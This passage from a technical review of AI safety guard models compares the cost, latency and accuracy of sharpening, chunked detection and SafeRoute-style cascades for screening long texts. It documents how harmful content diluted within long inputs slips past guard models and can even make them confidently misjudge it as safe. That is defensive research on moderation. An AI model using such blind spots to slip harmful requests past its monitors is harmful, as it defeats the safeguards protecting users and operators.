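These figures understate the computation needed for ordinary traffic, because flagged texts skip the second run and 58% of SafetyNIAH's texts are unsafe. Based on their published error rates, the six guard models pass about 48% of the texts at 256 words and 77% at 32,768. These shares match the extra computation for sharpening almost exactly. If nearly all texts are harmless and the guard model passes them, nearly all get a second run. Sharpening would then take about 2.0 times as much computation as a single call, and chunked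 detection would take about 3.5 times as much on the longest texts.

Of that 3.5, the first call accounts for 1 and rereading the text in segments accounts for another 1. The remaining 1.5 must come from repeating the guard model's instructions with every segment. Longer segments reduce this overhead. Serving software that caches the processed instructions also reduces it, provided the instructions come before the text.

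An operator could also skip the first, whole-text call and check only the segments. This lowers the five-set average by 0.1 points and would cut compute on the longest texts from about 3.5 to 2.5. But only the whole-text call includes all parts of a request spread over several segments, and the test sets contain few such attacks, if any.

Chen and colleagues did not measure delay, which is not simply proportional to the number of tokens processed. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so one pass over 40,000 tokens takes about 80 times as many comparisons as 80 passes over 500 tokens each. On very long texts, the second run for sharpening could therefore take longer than processing the segments, especially if the operator has enough hardware to process them in parallel. If the segments run one after another at 50 milliseconds each, 128 of them take 6.4 seconds.

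Artificial Analysis's latency figures for guard models don't show how long a server would take to check 128 segments at once, because the firm timed one request at a time on 450 benchmark prompts. It also timed OpenAI's moderation model through OpenAI's hosted service and the others on the firm's own servers, which makes the figures harder to compare. The firm notes that prompt checks can often run before or alongside the main model, which hides their delay. For long responses, an operator could check each segment as soon as the main model finishes writing it, so that only the last segment causes a wait. The operator would then have to drop the whole-text call or run it at the end.

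Routing by length doesn't always require a second run. kNNGuard compares a prompt's hidden states with labelled examples, and Ronchetti recommends giving it separate banks of short and long examples by default because this adds no running time. Window pooling, the other fix for long prompts, also runs the language model only once because it takes its additional hidden states from the same pass.

### Sending only difficult texts to a larger model

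Another way to limit computation is to run a small guard model on every text and a larger one only on difficult texts. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to decide which texts need the larger model. Their small model is Llama Guard 3 1B, and the larger one is Llama Guard 3 8B or Granite Guardian 3 8B.

A perfect router would use the larger model only where the small one is wrong and the larger one is right. For example, when a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman* and gets an answer about the game, the small Llama Guard flags the exchange, while the larger one correctly passes it. Such cases make up only 5% of the WildGuardMix test set, but a perfect router would raise F1 to 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small model alone and 0.71 for the larger one alone.

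To train the router, Lee and colleagues ran the small guard model and the larger model on WildGuardMix's training texts and labelled each text 1 if only the larger model was right and 0 otherwise. Because few texts were labelled 1, they added seven paraphrases of every text. The router is a small neural network that reads the small guard model's hidden state at the last token, so it adds little computation. If the router's score is above a set threshold, the text goes to the larger model.

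They also proved a limit on the cost of routing mistakes:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{perfect}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}$$

Here $R$ is the average loss, which penalises confident errors most, and $M$ measures how much the two guard models' losses typically differ. The bound is loose, since a router that chooses the wrong model on 4% of texts could still lose up to $0.2M$.

A simpler router, which needs no training, uses the larger model whenever the small model is uncertain. Lee and colleagues define uncertainty as an entropy above 0.5, which corresponds to a harm score between about 0.11 and 0.89. The table gives average F1 over six test sets, and total running time relative to the small model.

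| System | F1 with Llama Guard 3 8B | Time | F1 with Granite Guardian | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.679 | 1.0 | 0.679 | 1.0 |
| Larger model only | 0.750 | 4.2 | 0.760 | 5.6 |
| Uncertainty rule | 0.742 | 2.3 | 0.763 | 2.6 |
| SafeRoute | 0.748 | 1.8 | 0.761 | 1.9 |

SafeRoute matches the larger model's F1 in less than half the time. But the uncertainty rule gets almost the same F1 without any training, so the main benefit of training the router is a further 21% to 27% cut in running time.

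Calibrating the small model first can make the rule worse. After temperature scaling, the system with Llama Guard 3 8B took 4.7 times as long as the small model, longer than running the larger model on everything, because so many scores had moved into the uncertain range that most texts went through both models. The range therefore has to be chosen to suit the scores. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 sends only texts with scores between 0.10 and 0.20 to the next stage, while a margin of 0.15 sends everything up to 0.30, which in harmless traffic could be most texts.

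The first stage also has to be fast enough to justify a second. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), the expected delay with a share $p$ of texts passed on is

$$T = T_{\text{first}} + p\,(T_{\text{dispatch}} + T_{\text{second}})$$

The first model takes an average of 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the second takes 21.8 on a specialised chip. Using the second model for everything would be faster unless sending a text to the chip takes more than 17 milliseconds. The cascade still reduces the load on the chip, which may be the scarcer resource.

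None of this solves the problem of long texts. Lee and colleagues used standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of short texts. The larger Llama Guard they used catches only 14.5% of unsafe texts at 32,768 words. Dilution can also make a guard model confident that a harmful text is safe, and the uncertainty rule would then not pass the text on. The trained router might fail too, because dilution can also affect the hidden state it takes as input. An operator with long texts could also split them because of their length, however confident the first verdict is.

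### Matching the method to the conditions

Chen and colleagues recommend sharpening when token use or delay must stay low, and chunked detection when the guard model is closed or recall matters most. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools should favour letting safe content through, while child safety and clinical tools should accept more false alarms to avoid missing harmful content.

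In the table, "measured" means a published test covers the condition, though often with only a few guard models. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from other results and still needs a test.

| Condition | Favoured choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of up to about 1,000 words | Sharpening, or no method | Measured: sharpening adds 2 to 7 points of F1 |
| Texts of 2,000 words or more | Chunked detection | Measured: 3 to 22 points ahead of sharpening |
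| Guard model misses most harm by 4,096 words | Chunked detection | Measured: +26 to +40 points for three models based on Llama 3.1 |
| Guard model still catches at least 80% at 4,096 words | No method | Measured: −0.1 to +1.8 points for two models |
| Operator sees only verdicts | Chunked detection | Measured |
| Operator can change the model's attention, and false positives must stay low | Sharpening | Measured: false positive rate up 5 points on SafetyNIAH, against 12.5 for chunked detection |
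| Short texts, and a large guard model is too slow | Uncertainty rule, or SafeRoute if training is possible | Measured for two pairs of models |
| Guard model fails only on the longest texts, and most traffic is that long | Chunked detection | Inferred from recall at 32,768 words |
| Guard model is weak on short texts too | Another guard model, or a lower threshold | Inferred |
| Many unreadable answers | Read scores from the label tokens or block these texts, then test again | Inferred |
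| Existing false positive rate is already too high | A method that can remove flags, such as RST-Guarder | Inferred for any particular guard model from the overall reduction that Zhang and Wan report |
| Harmful texts are very rare | Longer segments or sharpening, with a strict limit on false positives | Inferred from error rates on test sets |
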